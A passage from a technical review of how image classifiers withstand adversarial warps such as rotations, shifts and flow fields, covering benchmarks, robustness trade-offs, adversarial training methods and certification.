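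On MNIST, noise training reduced robustness mainly to shifts. When the grid contained only shifts, the standard network was 89.8 per cent accurate and the noise-trained one 34.1 per cent. With only rotations, both stayed close to 71 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network did slightly worse than the standard one against shifts alone and rotations alone, partly because it made more mistakes on unaltered images.

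Gradient search fails here because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle or shift changes. An image might fool the network at 7 degrees, be classified correctly at 12 and fool it again at 20. A gradient search that starts at 11 degrees can stop at a low peak between 7 and 20. On MNIST there were fewer such peaks, but large flat regions gave the search no slope to follow. Earlier experiments with noise found that different local peaks reach about the same loss, so it matters little which one the search finds. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the uneven loss is a much greater obstacle when there are only three parameters.

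This casts some doubt on ADef's results for noise-trained networks. ADef's limit allows it to shift a whole image by up to 3 pixels. The grid of shifts fooled a noise-trained MNIST network on about two thirds of digits, whereas ADef fooled MNIST-A on 6.7 per cent and MNIST-B on 20.4 per cent. The comparison is loose because the networks differed and some of the diagonal shifts were longer than 3 pixels. Still, ADef follows gradients, so it may have missed simple shifts that would have worked.

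Engstrom and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation for their results, that rotating or shifting an image pushes part of the object out of the frame. They trained networks on images padded with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture visible. Grid search still lowered the accuracy of the standard networks to 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 per cent on ImageNet. They also combined rotations and shifts with pixel-bounded noise, and found that the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses. They concluded that robustness to noise is largely separate from robustness to these warps.

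### Training on rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues found that randomly rotating and shifting the training images worked well as a defence on MNIST but barely helped on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.0 to 66.0 per cent.

They did better by trying ten random warps of each training image and training only on the one with the highest loss. This requires ten forward passes and one backward pass per image, and training takes about six times as long. The network can also use voting, which means classifying several copies of the input image and giving the most common answer. Each copy is randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5 per cent of the image's width. The table shows percentage accuracy under grid search.

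| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst of ten, with voting | 97.0 | 77.3 | 56.5 |

Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was 76.1 per cent after worst-of-ten training. Training on a somewhat wider range of warps than the attacker could use, together with voting, raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 81.5 per cent. Voting was less useful without special training. With voting, the standard MNIST network's accuracy under attack fell from 26.0 to 18.8 per cent, and the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.6 to 80.4 per cent.

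### ImageNet-UA and its elastic attack

A developer who trains against rotations may later face a different warp. The ImageNet-UA benchmark addresses this situation by testing classifiers on attacks that their developers are not supposed to use in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced it in the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, with six test attacks including Elastic. The others add different kinds of noise or imitate fog and snow.

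Elastic gives each pixel its own vector, as stAdv does, but instead of penalising roughness, it limits each horizontal and vertical component to at most ε. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of about 3 pixels then smooths the field. An attacker can therefore measure accuracy at a series of fixed warp sizes by increasing ε.

Kang and colleagues matched the sizes of different attacks by how hard they are to defend against. They trained ResNet-50 networks against each attack on 100 ImageNet classes and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached at each attack size, which they called the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). For each attack, they considered sizes ranging from one that such training can almost neutralise to one that lowers the trained network's accuracy below 25 per cent or confuses people. They then picked six sizes for each attack so that the ATA values were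 similar across attacks.

Their figures give a rough conversion between noise and warps. With noise of 8/255, the best trained network reached 66.9 per cent accuracy. With Elastic, it reached 75.6 per cent at a limit of 4 pixels and 57.0 per cent at 8 pixels. By this standard, noise of 8/255 is about as hard to defend against as a warp with a limit between 4 and 8 pixels before smoothing. But the conversion depends on how well the training works, so an attack that is hard to train against will seem strong even if its warps are barely visible. Elastic needed 30 optimisation steps per training image, against 10 for most of the other attacks.

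A network's score against one attack is

UAR = 100 × (sum of its accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the six ATA values)

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 24.9 against Elastic and 2.7 against pixel-bounded noise. The six ATA values for Elastic average 67 per cent, so the Elastic score corresponds to a mean accuracy of about 17 per cent.

Testing at several sizes matters because the result can change with size. Kang and colleagues trained one network on L2 noise, which has a limit on its total Euclidean size instead of a limit per pixel. The network seemed to resist Elastic well at small sizes, but its accuracy collapsed at large ones. A test at a single small size would have suggested that robustness to noise carries over to warps.

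Stronger noise training also stopped helping beyond a certain point. Increasing the noise budget in training from 4/255 to 32/255 raised the score against pixel-bounded noise from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average score against the six unseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Training on L2 noise did better, with an average of up to 50.7. These averages combine Elastic with five other attacks, but Kang and colleagues report that L2 training greatly improved the score against Elastic too.

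Training on warps also protects against pixel-bounded noise. Networks trained only on Elastic scored 31 to 37 against this noise, compared with 7.3 for a network without adversarial training. PGD broke every warp-trained network in ADef's tests, but this may be because it had a budget of 0.3, whereas UAR includes noise as faint as 1/255. The warp-trained MNIST networks might also have withstood fainter noise.

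### Noise-trained networks and newer classifiers

Kaufmann and colleagues later rebuilt the benchmark with eight main attacks, of which Elastic is the only warp taken from earlier work. They reported accuracy at a medium attack size instead of UAR. The Elastic warps seldom hid what a picture showed, as the majority label among four human raters was correct for 92.0 per cent of Elastic images, compared with 95.4 per cent of unaltered ones.

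The table shows some of their results on ImageNet, in per cent. The noise column gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Noise | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on noise of 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 noise | 56.1 | 34.1 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on noise of 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 23.8 |
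| ViT-base, trained on noise of 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
| Swin-base | 85.3 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3 | 0.0 | 42.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 42.6 |

Noise training gives some protection against the Elastic warp, but less than CutMix, an ordinary training technique that pastes a piece of one training image into another. The ResNet-50 rows are the cleanest comparison because the architecture stays the same. Noise training raised accuracy under Elastic from 4.4 to 11.8 per cent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by more than 20 points. CutMix raised accuracy under Elastic to 17.9 per cent without a comparable loss, though it barely improved accuracy against noise.

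The larger classifiers without adversarial training did better still. Swin-base and ConvNeXt-V2-huge lost all their accuracy to noise, yet beat both of the newer noise-trained classifiers under Elastic. A classifier with no measurable robustness to noise can therefore withstand more warps than one trained to resist noise. These networks also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the table doesn't show that noise training harmed the newer classifiers.

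DINOv2's score against noise was too high because the attack was weak. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced plain PGD with a stronger combination of attacks, the model's accuracy fell from 15.3 per cent to zero. They didn't try a stronger version of Elastic, so DINOv2's 42.6 per cent against that attack may also be too high. Gradient search does seem to be the right kind of attack for free-form changes, though not for rotations. Averaged over the benchmark's attacks, accuracy was 7.2 per cent under gradient search and 74.1 per cent under a random search with 1,000 tries per image.

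These scores describe encoders from 2023 and earlier. The 2026 wrinkle attack by Hu and colleagues on CLIP models suggests that large encoders remain vulnerable to warps, though part of its effect may come from the darkening.

### Two warp attacks, two answers

Dai and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of warp attack matters. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with either L2 noise or pixel-bounded noise of 8/255, then tested both networks on attacks not used in training. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and "own noise" means the kind used in training.

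| Training | Unaltered | Own noise | stAdv | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 noise | 91.1 | 70.0 | 0.8 | 45.1 |
| Pixel-bounded noise | 85.5 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 51.0 |

Elastic is derived from stAdv, yet the two attacks lead to opposite conclusions about the same networks. One likely reason is that Elastic smooths its flow field, so it can't move individual pixels as freely as stAdv can. Wider smoothing also made ADef less successful. The other likely reason is the size of the warps each attack allows. Dai and colleagues limited stAdv to 0.05 and described this as the original bound, but in the paper by Xiao and colleagues 0.05 is the weight of the penalty, not a limit on displacement. If the limit uses coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image, it is about 0.8 pixel. If it is in pixels, 0.05 seems too small to do such damage.

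It is also unclear how much of the 45 to 51 per cent under Elastic is due to noise training, because the comparison doesn't include a network without noise training. Kaufmann and colleagues' results suggest that it helps more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. It raised average accuracy over their eight attacks from 7.4 to 39.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 1.6 to 10.0 per cent on ImageNet.

### Same noise score, different protection

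Dai and colleagues also give a mathematical account of when robustness to one attack should carry over to another. Let L₁ and L₂ be a network's average losses under two attacks, with L₁ the larger, and let h(x) be its logits for image x. Then, with high probability,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average of ( max over attack 1 of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ + max over attack 2 of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ) + D

Here M describes how quickly the loss can change with the logits, and D allows for sampling error. If neither attack can move the logits far, the two losses must be close. Ordinary noise training trains the model only to classify noisy images correctly, so the logits may still move a long way. It also doesn't directly limit how far a warp can move them.

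This led Dai and colleagues to add a penalty for how far noise moves the logits. They trained one network on L2 noise with the penalty and another without it. Both classified about 70 per cent of images correctly under L2 noise. Under stAdv, the network trained without the penalty was right on 2.1 per cent of images and the one trained with it on 48.2 per cent, although neither had trained on warps. The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two percentage points.

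The formula doesn't guarantee this improvement, because reducing the first distance lowers the bound but the second could stay large. The gain against stAdv may also be smaller than it looks. Dai and colleagues used only 20 optimisation steps for stAdv, and a penalty that makes the logits change more slowly might make a gradient attack less effective. The same kind of penalty made little difference under Elastic. In a related experiment with a weaker penalty, accuracy rose only from 45.1 to 48.8 per cent.

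A ranking based on noise alone would place these two networks close together. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that covered pixel-bounded noise, L2 noise and common corruptions such as blur, but no optimised warps. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) includes stAdv among nine types of attack and tests each at 20 strengths, so it can distinguish between networks with similar noise scores.

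## Can a model be made robust to warps, and at what cost?

Developers can train a classifier to withstand many small warps, but this usually reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. Training the same network to withstand noise as well reduces that accuracy further. In one test on CIFAR-10, a network trained on both kept 60 per cent accuracy under small warps and 50 per cent under noise, but it misclassified almost a quarter of unaltered images. Simple mathematical models show why robustness to warps can conflict with robustness to noise, though the conflict is weaker for real pictures than in these models.

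### A task in which noise and movement conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, analysed an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each "image" has one strong feature, whose value is close to the label, and d weak features, each of which leans very slightly towards it. For an image with label y, the features are

x₀ ~ N(y, 1/α²),  x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1),  η = α/√d

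where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and α is a constant.

With α = 3 and d = 10,000, η is 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless, because its mean of 0.03 is tiny compared with its random variation of about 1. But for a +1 image, the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time. The strong feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of one third, so its sign is right equally often.

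Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature moves the mean of their sum from 300 to −300, so a classifier that relies on the sum is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The strong feature drops only from about 1 to 0.94, which has little effect.

A spatial attacker instead swaps the strong feature with a weak one at one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. The sum stays the same, but a classifier that relies on the strong feature's usual position now gets a weak feature there, and the attacker can choose one with the wrong sign.

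A better classifier would have to determine which attack was used. Suppose the usual position holds a value near +1 while the weak features average −0.03. This could be a +1 image in which noise has reversed the weak features, or a −1 image in which the attacker has swapped the strong feature with a weak feature near +1. Of 49 weak features, about two lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so the attacker can usually find one. The only other clue is the displaced strong feature, a single value near −1 among many weak features with similar values.

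Tramèr and Boneh prove that this clue helps a classifier little. For any classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N). Giving every image the same label yields an average error of 1/2, so for large N no classifier does much better. The O(1/√N) term omits a constant factor, so for N = 49, the value 1/√49, or one seventh, indicates only the rough size of the possible advantage.

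Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, prove a similar trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to random rotations and shifts. Part of their proof uses a cyclic code, a set of sequences in which shifting any member, with the end wrapping round to the start, gives another member. Any two sequences differ in at least three eighths of their places, yet the noise in the proof is at most 4/√d per feature. In their experiments with real networks, robustness to rotations and shifts fell steadily as they increased the noise used in training. They propose a curriculum that gradually makes both kinds of training image harder.

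### Both attacks on the same image

The bound of Tramèr and Boneh covers an attacker who uses either noise or movement. They also studied an attacker who splits a budget between the two, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. For a class of linear classifiers in their artificial task, they prove that this attacker does more damage than one who picks the better single attack for each image. The same was true for their best networks, where switching from the single attack to the mixed one lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent on MNIST and from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent on CIFAR-10.

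Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, let the attacker use both budgets in full. They prove that no linear classifier can exceed 50 per cent accuracy under this attack in nearly the same artificial task, though one can exceed 99 per cent without an attack. The proof assumes that the strong feature can move to one eighth of all positions. In an MNIST image that is 98 positions, twice as many as shifts of up to 3 pixels allow. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, which may do better.

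Rowe and colleagues then trained such networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the largest difference between a network's outputs for an unaltered image and an altered copy. They used the worst-of-ten search from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* to find a damaging rotation and shift during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Unaltered | Noise | Rotation and shift | Both together |
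|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 93.7 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 3.5 |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Whichever of the two is worse | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 14.3 |
| Both together | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 19.4 |
| All three kinds in turn | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 35.3 |

Adding rotations to noise-based training raised the network's accuracy under rotations from 18.5 to 77.4 per cent. Its accuracy fell by only about 2 points under noise and by almost nothing on unaltered images. Combined attacks remained much harder to withstand. Even the 35.3 per cent accuracy under these attacks may be too high, because the test attack found the most damaging rotation before adding noise, and a rotation that does little harm alone might do more when combined with noise.

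### Which assumptions real images break

Tramèr and Boneh's own experiments also show a moderate trade-off. On CIFAR-10, their network trained only on noise of 4/255 withstood that noise on 71.0 per cent of images, and the one trained only on rotations and shifts withstood those on about 83 per cent. If there were no trade-off, a single network could withstand the worse of the two attacks on up to 71.0 per cent of images. Their best network did so on 65.7 per cent. On MNIST the corresponding figures were 91.4 and 83.8 per cent. These gaps of 5 to 8 points are far smaller than the drop in the artificial task, where accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.

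The weak features in that task are interchangeable, so nothing around the strong feature shows where it has moved. In a photograph, an object's parts move together, and a network can recognise a rotated ear by the rotated head next to it. Photographs also contain more than one piece of strong evidence, such as a dog's muzzle, legs and outline. The noise budget in the artificial task is just large enough to reverse all the weak evidence, but a budget of 4/255 on photographs may not be. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data and don't prove that adversarial examples are inevitable.

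They also point out a trick that would not work on the artificial task. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a program could send images with such pixels to the rotation-trained network and all others to the noise-trained one. Its accuracy would average about 77 per cent over the two attacks, compared with 73.0 per cent for the best network trained on both. The trick would fail against an attacker who rotates an image and then adds noise, and it would not help against small free-form warps, which need not leave black edges.

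Part of the remaining gap may come from a lack of training data. The networks trained on both attacks classified all their training images correctly but did less well on new ones.

### Training on sub-pixel warps and noise

Rotations have three parameters, so a developer can try several. *Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) adapts PGD to free-form flows. It limits each flow vector to 0.3 pixels, about 1 per cent of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. At each step, the attack moves every flow vector a fixed length in the direction of its gradient, then shortens any vector longer than the limit. With a step length of 0.15 pixels, a gradient of (3, 4) moves the vector by (0.09, 0.12).

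The joint attack produces the image x ∘ (id + τ) + r, where τ is the flow and r is the noise. In each round it updates τ, applies it, and computes a new gradient on the warped image to update r. The extra gradient slows training but seems worth it. In a comparison of faster training variants, networks trained with the extra gradient reached 68.0 per cent accuracy under warps, compared with 44.9 per cent for networks trained with one gradient for both updates.

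The table shows accuracy in per cent for the networks that Zhang and Wang trained with several attack steps per image. The noise budget is 8/255.

| Training images | Unaltered | Noise | Warp | Warp and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 85.7 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 11.6 |
| Warps | 91.0 | 18.7 | 70.8 | 13.4 |
| Warps and noise | 76.4 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 29.6 |

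Movements of less than a third of a pixel fooled the ordinary network on almost every image. Training on warps prevented most of these errors but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.6 points. Training on both warps and noise lowered it by 19.2 points. The combined training gave better accuracy under noise than training on noise alone, but the networks trained on warps also made three times as many passes through the data, which may explain some of the difference.

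Zhang and Wang got much better figures with only one attack step per training image: 92.1 per cent on unaltered images, 64.0 under noise, 68.0 under warps and 53.1 under both. These figures look too good, because accuracy under noise fell from 64.0 to 52.7 per cent when they ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 20. The drop suggests that the network's gradients had steered the shorter attack in poor directions, and an even longer attack might lower the figure further. Zhang and Wang ran the 100-step test only for noise, so the accuracy under warps may be too high as well.

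### Balancing several attacks

Sun and colleagues trained networks on increasingly strong noise attacks and tested them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects. As the networks became more robust to noise, they also became more robust to free-form flows, but they tended to become less robust to rotations and shifts. Sun and colleagues also observed that flow attacks mostly shuffle nearby pixels and seldom change an object's shape, which may explain this result. Shuffled pixels change local brightness much as noise does, whereas a rotation moves whole shapes. The conflict that Tramèr and Boneh describe therefore seems to apply mainly to large, coordinated movements.

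Sun and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on maps of the pixels that most affect a network's output. Networks trained on noise or flow respond mainly to outlines, while those trained on rotations respond to more of the picture, perhaps because an outline can appear in many places.

A developer who wants every kind of robustness has to decide how much each should count. Sun and colleagues minimise

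α₀L₀ + α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + α₃L₃

where L₀ is the loss on unaltered images, the other three are the losses under noise, flows and rotations, and the weights α add up to 1. At every training step, a small optimisation chooses the weights that make the four weighted losses as equal as possible, subject to α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + α₃L₃ = r. The developer sets r. The name Pareto adversarial training comes from the aim of reaching a state in which no loss can fall without another rising.

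In a simpler case with one attack, the loss is 1 on unaltered images and 4 under the attack. Setting r = 0.8 gives the attack a weight of 0.2 and the unaltered images a weight of 0.8, so both weighted losses are 0.8. Setting r = 2 raises the attack's weight to 0.5. A larger r thus shifts weight from ordinary accuracy to robustness.

The published attack scores need converting before they can be compared with accuracy on unaltered images. With equal fixed weights, a CIFAR-10 network scored 82.5 per cent under flow attacks but only 56.4 per cent on unaltered images. That is possible only if the attack score leaves out images the network had already misclassified, a convention that Sun and colleagues state for another experiment in the same paper. Multiplying each attack score by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the approximate share of all test images that the network still classifies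 correctly under attack. Each attack score is an average over several attack strengths.

| Training | Unaltered | Noise | Flow | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 56.4 | 36 | 46 | 29 |
| Pareto, r = 3.5 | 82.6 | 44 | 66 | 55 |
| Pareto, r = 3.7 | 79.7 | 47 | 62 | 54 |
| Pareto, r = 4.0 | 71.7 | 45 | 58 | 43 |
| Pareto, r = 4.2 | 61.5 | 40 | 51 | 32 |

The setting r = 4.0 had the best published total. After the conversion, r = 3.5 is clearly better on unaltered images, flows and rotations, and only about a point worse under noise. Pushing further for robustness mostly made the network worse at everything.

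These networks trained on strong noise of up to 16/255. With milder noise, equal weights did almost as well as Pareto training (a total score of 127 against 131). Adjustable weights seem to help mainly by stopping one strong attack from dominating the training.

### Training within a perceptual limit

All these methods need a list of attacks in advance. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, instead train on any change that keeps the LPIPS distance within a limit ε. Their attack maximises

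margin − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where the margin is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, and d is the LPIPS distance between the original x and the altered image x′. With ε = 0.5, an image at a distance of 0.4 incurs no penalty, and one at 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.2λ. The attack changes pixel values freely, so it can imitate noise, a warp or something in between.

A pixel limit wide enough to include stAdv's warps would also admit very strong noise, and training on that noise would ruin the classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS gives similar distances to noise and warps that people notice about equally often, so a moderate LPIPS limit can include both.

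They computed LPIPS either with the network being trained ("own features") or with a fixed AlexNet, an older classifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, they set the attack limits so that people noticed the different attacks at similar rates.

| Training | CIFAR-10: unaltered | Noise | stAdv | ImageNet-100: unaltered | Noise | stAdv |
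|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 86.8 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 |
| stAdv warps | 86.2 | 0.1 | 53.9 | 77.1 | 2.6 | 65.3 |
| Worst of several attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 40.0 | – | – | – |
| LPIPS, own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 75.7 | 46.8 | 39.0 |

Training on stAdv gave networks almost no protection against noise, and vice versa. LPIPS training gave substantial protection against both, although it used neither attack. It also took about a quarter as long as training on the worst of several attacks. With AlexNet, the LPIPS-trained network even withstood more warps on CIFAR-10 than the network trained on warps, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 14.6 points lower.

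The figures for noise are probably more reliable than those for warps, because Laidlaw and colleagues tested noise with AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks, and had no comparable suite for stAdv. Their own strongest attack, limited by LPIPS, cut accuracy to at most 9.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 per cent on ImageNet-100. The networks are therefore far from robust to everything the perceptual limit allows, which includes changes that are neither plain noise nor plain warps.

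It may be possible to make a model robust to some warps with less loss of ordinary accuracy. The penalty that Dai and colleagues place on changes in the logits also protected against stAdv and reduced accuracy only slightly, though it did little against Elastic.

### Learned warps in the training of SAM 2

*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) uses adversarial warps to train the mask decoder of SAM 2, a segmentation model. In its method, RUAC, one network warps the training images and another recolours them. The decoder also estimates its uncertainty about each pixel.

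The warp network receives the encoder's features and the true mask of an object, and outputs a number z for each flow component. RUAC converts this into a displacement of ε · (2σ(z) − 1), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, so the displacement lies between −ε and ε. RUAC also subtracts the average displacement so that the network can't just slide the whole picture.

A gradient reversal layer lets a single backward pass train the decoder to lower its loss and the warp network to raise it. The layer leaves the flow unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. Without the flip, gradient descent would train the warp network to lower the decoder's loss too. This method avoids the repeated attack steps of PGD, and the whole training run took about six hours on eight graphics cards.

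The true mask has to be warped with the image. If the flow widened a cup by ten pixels on one side and the mask stayed the same, the mask would mark a strip of the cup as background, and the decoder would learn to exclude that strip.

The developers trained on MOSE, a collection of video scenes, and tested on 23 other datasets, with three clicks per object. The score, from 0 to 100, averages the overlap of the masks and the accuracy of their outlines.

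| Extra training images | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.87 |
| PGD noise | 79.90 |
| Warps alone | 80.4 |
| Colour changes alone | 80.7 |
| Random noise | 80.81 |
| Warps and colour changes (RUAC) | 81.62 |

Learned warps alone helped less than random noise did. Combining them with colour changes gave the best result, but it was less than two points better than using no extra images. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, accounts for more than a quarter of that gain. Without extra images, the new decoder scored only 55.4 there, against 64.2 for the original SAM 2, and RUAC raised the score to 66.7.

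The improvement in the uncertainty estimates was larger. One measure is the share of image patches where the model is either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. RUAC raised it from 55.4 to 63.7 per cent on the unfamiliar datasets, but on MOSE it fell from 86.9 to 81.6 per cent.

These scores measure how well the model performs on unfamiliar images. They don't measure resistance to an attacker, because nobody optimised the test images against the finished model. The developers describe their goal as better uncertainty estimates "rather than worst-case robustness". RUAC also keeps the image encoder frozen, so an attack that targets the encoder, such as UAD, would produce the same distorted features as before, and only the decoder could compensate for them.

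### Changing the network or the input

A network's design can provide some protection against warps. In a rotation-equivariant network, rotating the input rotates the features in a predictable way, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), such networks tended to be more accurate than ordinary ones under the stAdv attack on MNIST, probably because a smooth flow rotates small patches of the image by different amounts. This design need not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the equivariant network misclassified 6.1 per cent of them, against 8.9 per cent for the ordinary one.

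Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the image first, for example with a blur or a generative model that removes noise. Faint noise leaves specks that don't belong in a natural image. Warps are harder to remove because a stroke moved by half a pixel still looks plausible, and nothing in the image shows where it was. Purification should work better against jagged flows, which leave visible irregularities along edges.

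Any test of purification must also let the attacker account for it, because the blur that Xiao and colleagues tried became almost useless once they included it in the optimisation of the warps.

### Proving that no small warp works

A certificate is a proof that every warp within stated limits leaves the network's answer for a particular image unchanged. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because it may have missed a harmful warp. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program finds such a proof. It can't exceed the network's accuracy under the worst permitted warp of each image, and it may be much lower, because the program can fail to find a proof even when no permitted warp changes the answer.

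Ruoss and colleagues produced the first certificates against free-form flows. Their program uses the range of values each pixel can reach to work out which outputs the network could give. If the correct class scores highest in every case, the image is certified as robust. Larger displacements widen the ranges and make a proof less likely.

Limiting the difference between neighbouring flow vectors can make a failed robustness proof succeed. Suppose brightness rises by 0.5 per pixel across two neighbouring pixels, and the correct class leads by 0.3 plus any change in the first pixel minus any change in the second. If each read position can move by half a pixel, each value can rise or fall by up to 0.25. A proof that treats the pixels separately must allow for the first falling by 0.25 while the second rises by 0.25. The lead could then be 0.3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.2, so the proof fails. If neighbouring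 vectors may differ by at most 0.1 pixel, the two changes can differ by at most 0.05, so the lead stays at 0.25 or more and the proof succeeds. Ruoss and colleagues found that they needed such constraints to certify smooth flows effectively.

Tracking ranges through every layer becomes difficult in large networks. *DeformRS* (2021) instead uses randomised smoothing, which treats the network as a black box. The classifier labels many randomly warped copies of an image and returns the most common label. A small additional warp changes the distribution of these copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

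If the random changes to the warp's parameters follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard guarantee covers any change up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower bound on the probability of the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 pixel and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 pixel.

The number of copies limits the guarantee. If the model gives the same answer for all of 1,000 copies, one can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives R = 1.23 pixels for the same σ. Increasing σ would extend the guarantee, but it would also distort the copies more, so the model would classify fewer of them correctly.

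R also limits the combined Euclidean length of all the parameter changes, so its meaning depends on how many parameters the warp has. For a horizontal shift, which has one parameter, R = 0.64 covers a shift of up to 0.64 pixel. For a free-form flow on a 32-by-32 image, moving all 1,024 vectors by s pixels gives a combined length of 32s, so the same R covers a uniform shift of only 0.02 pixel. A certificate for free-form flows may therefore guarantee little about robustness to coordinated movement, even though it covers moving any single vector by 0.64 pixel.

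Interpolation also makes rotations harder to certify. Smoothing arguments are simplest when two successive transformations are equivalent to one of the same kind. *TSS* (2020) calls such transformations resolvable. Rotations on a pixel grid are not resolvable, because turning an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 interpolates it twice and gives slightly different pixel values from a single turn of 15 degrees. A certificate must also bound this difference, and *TSS* adds a separate analysis for rotations.
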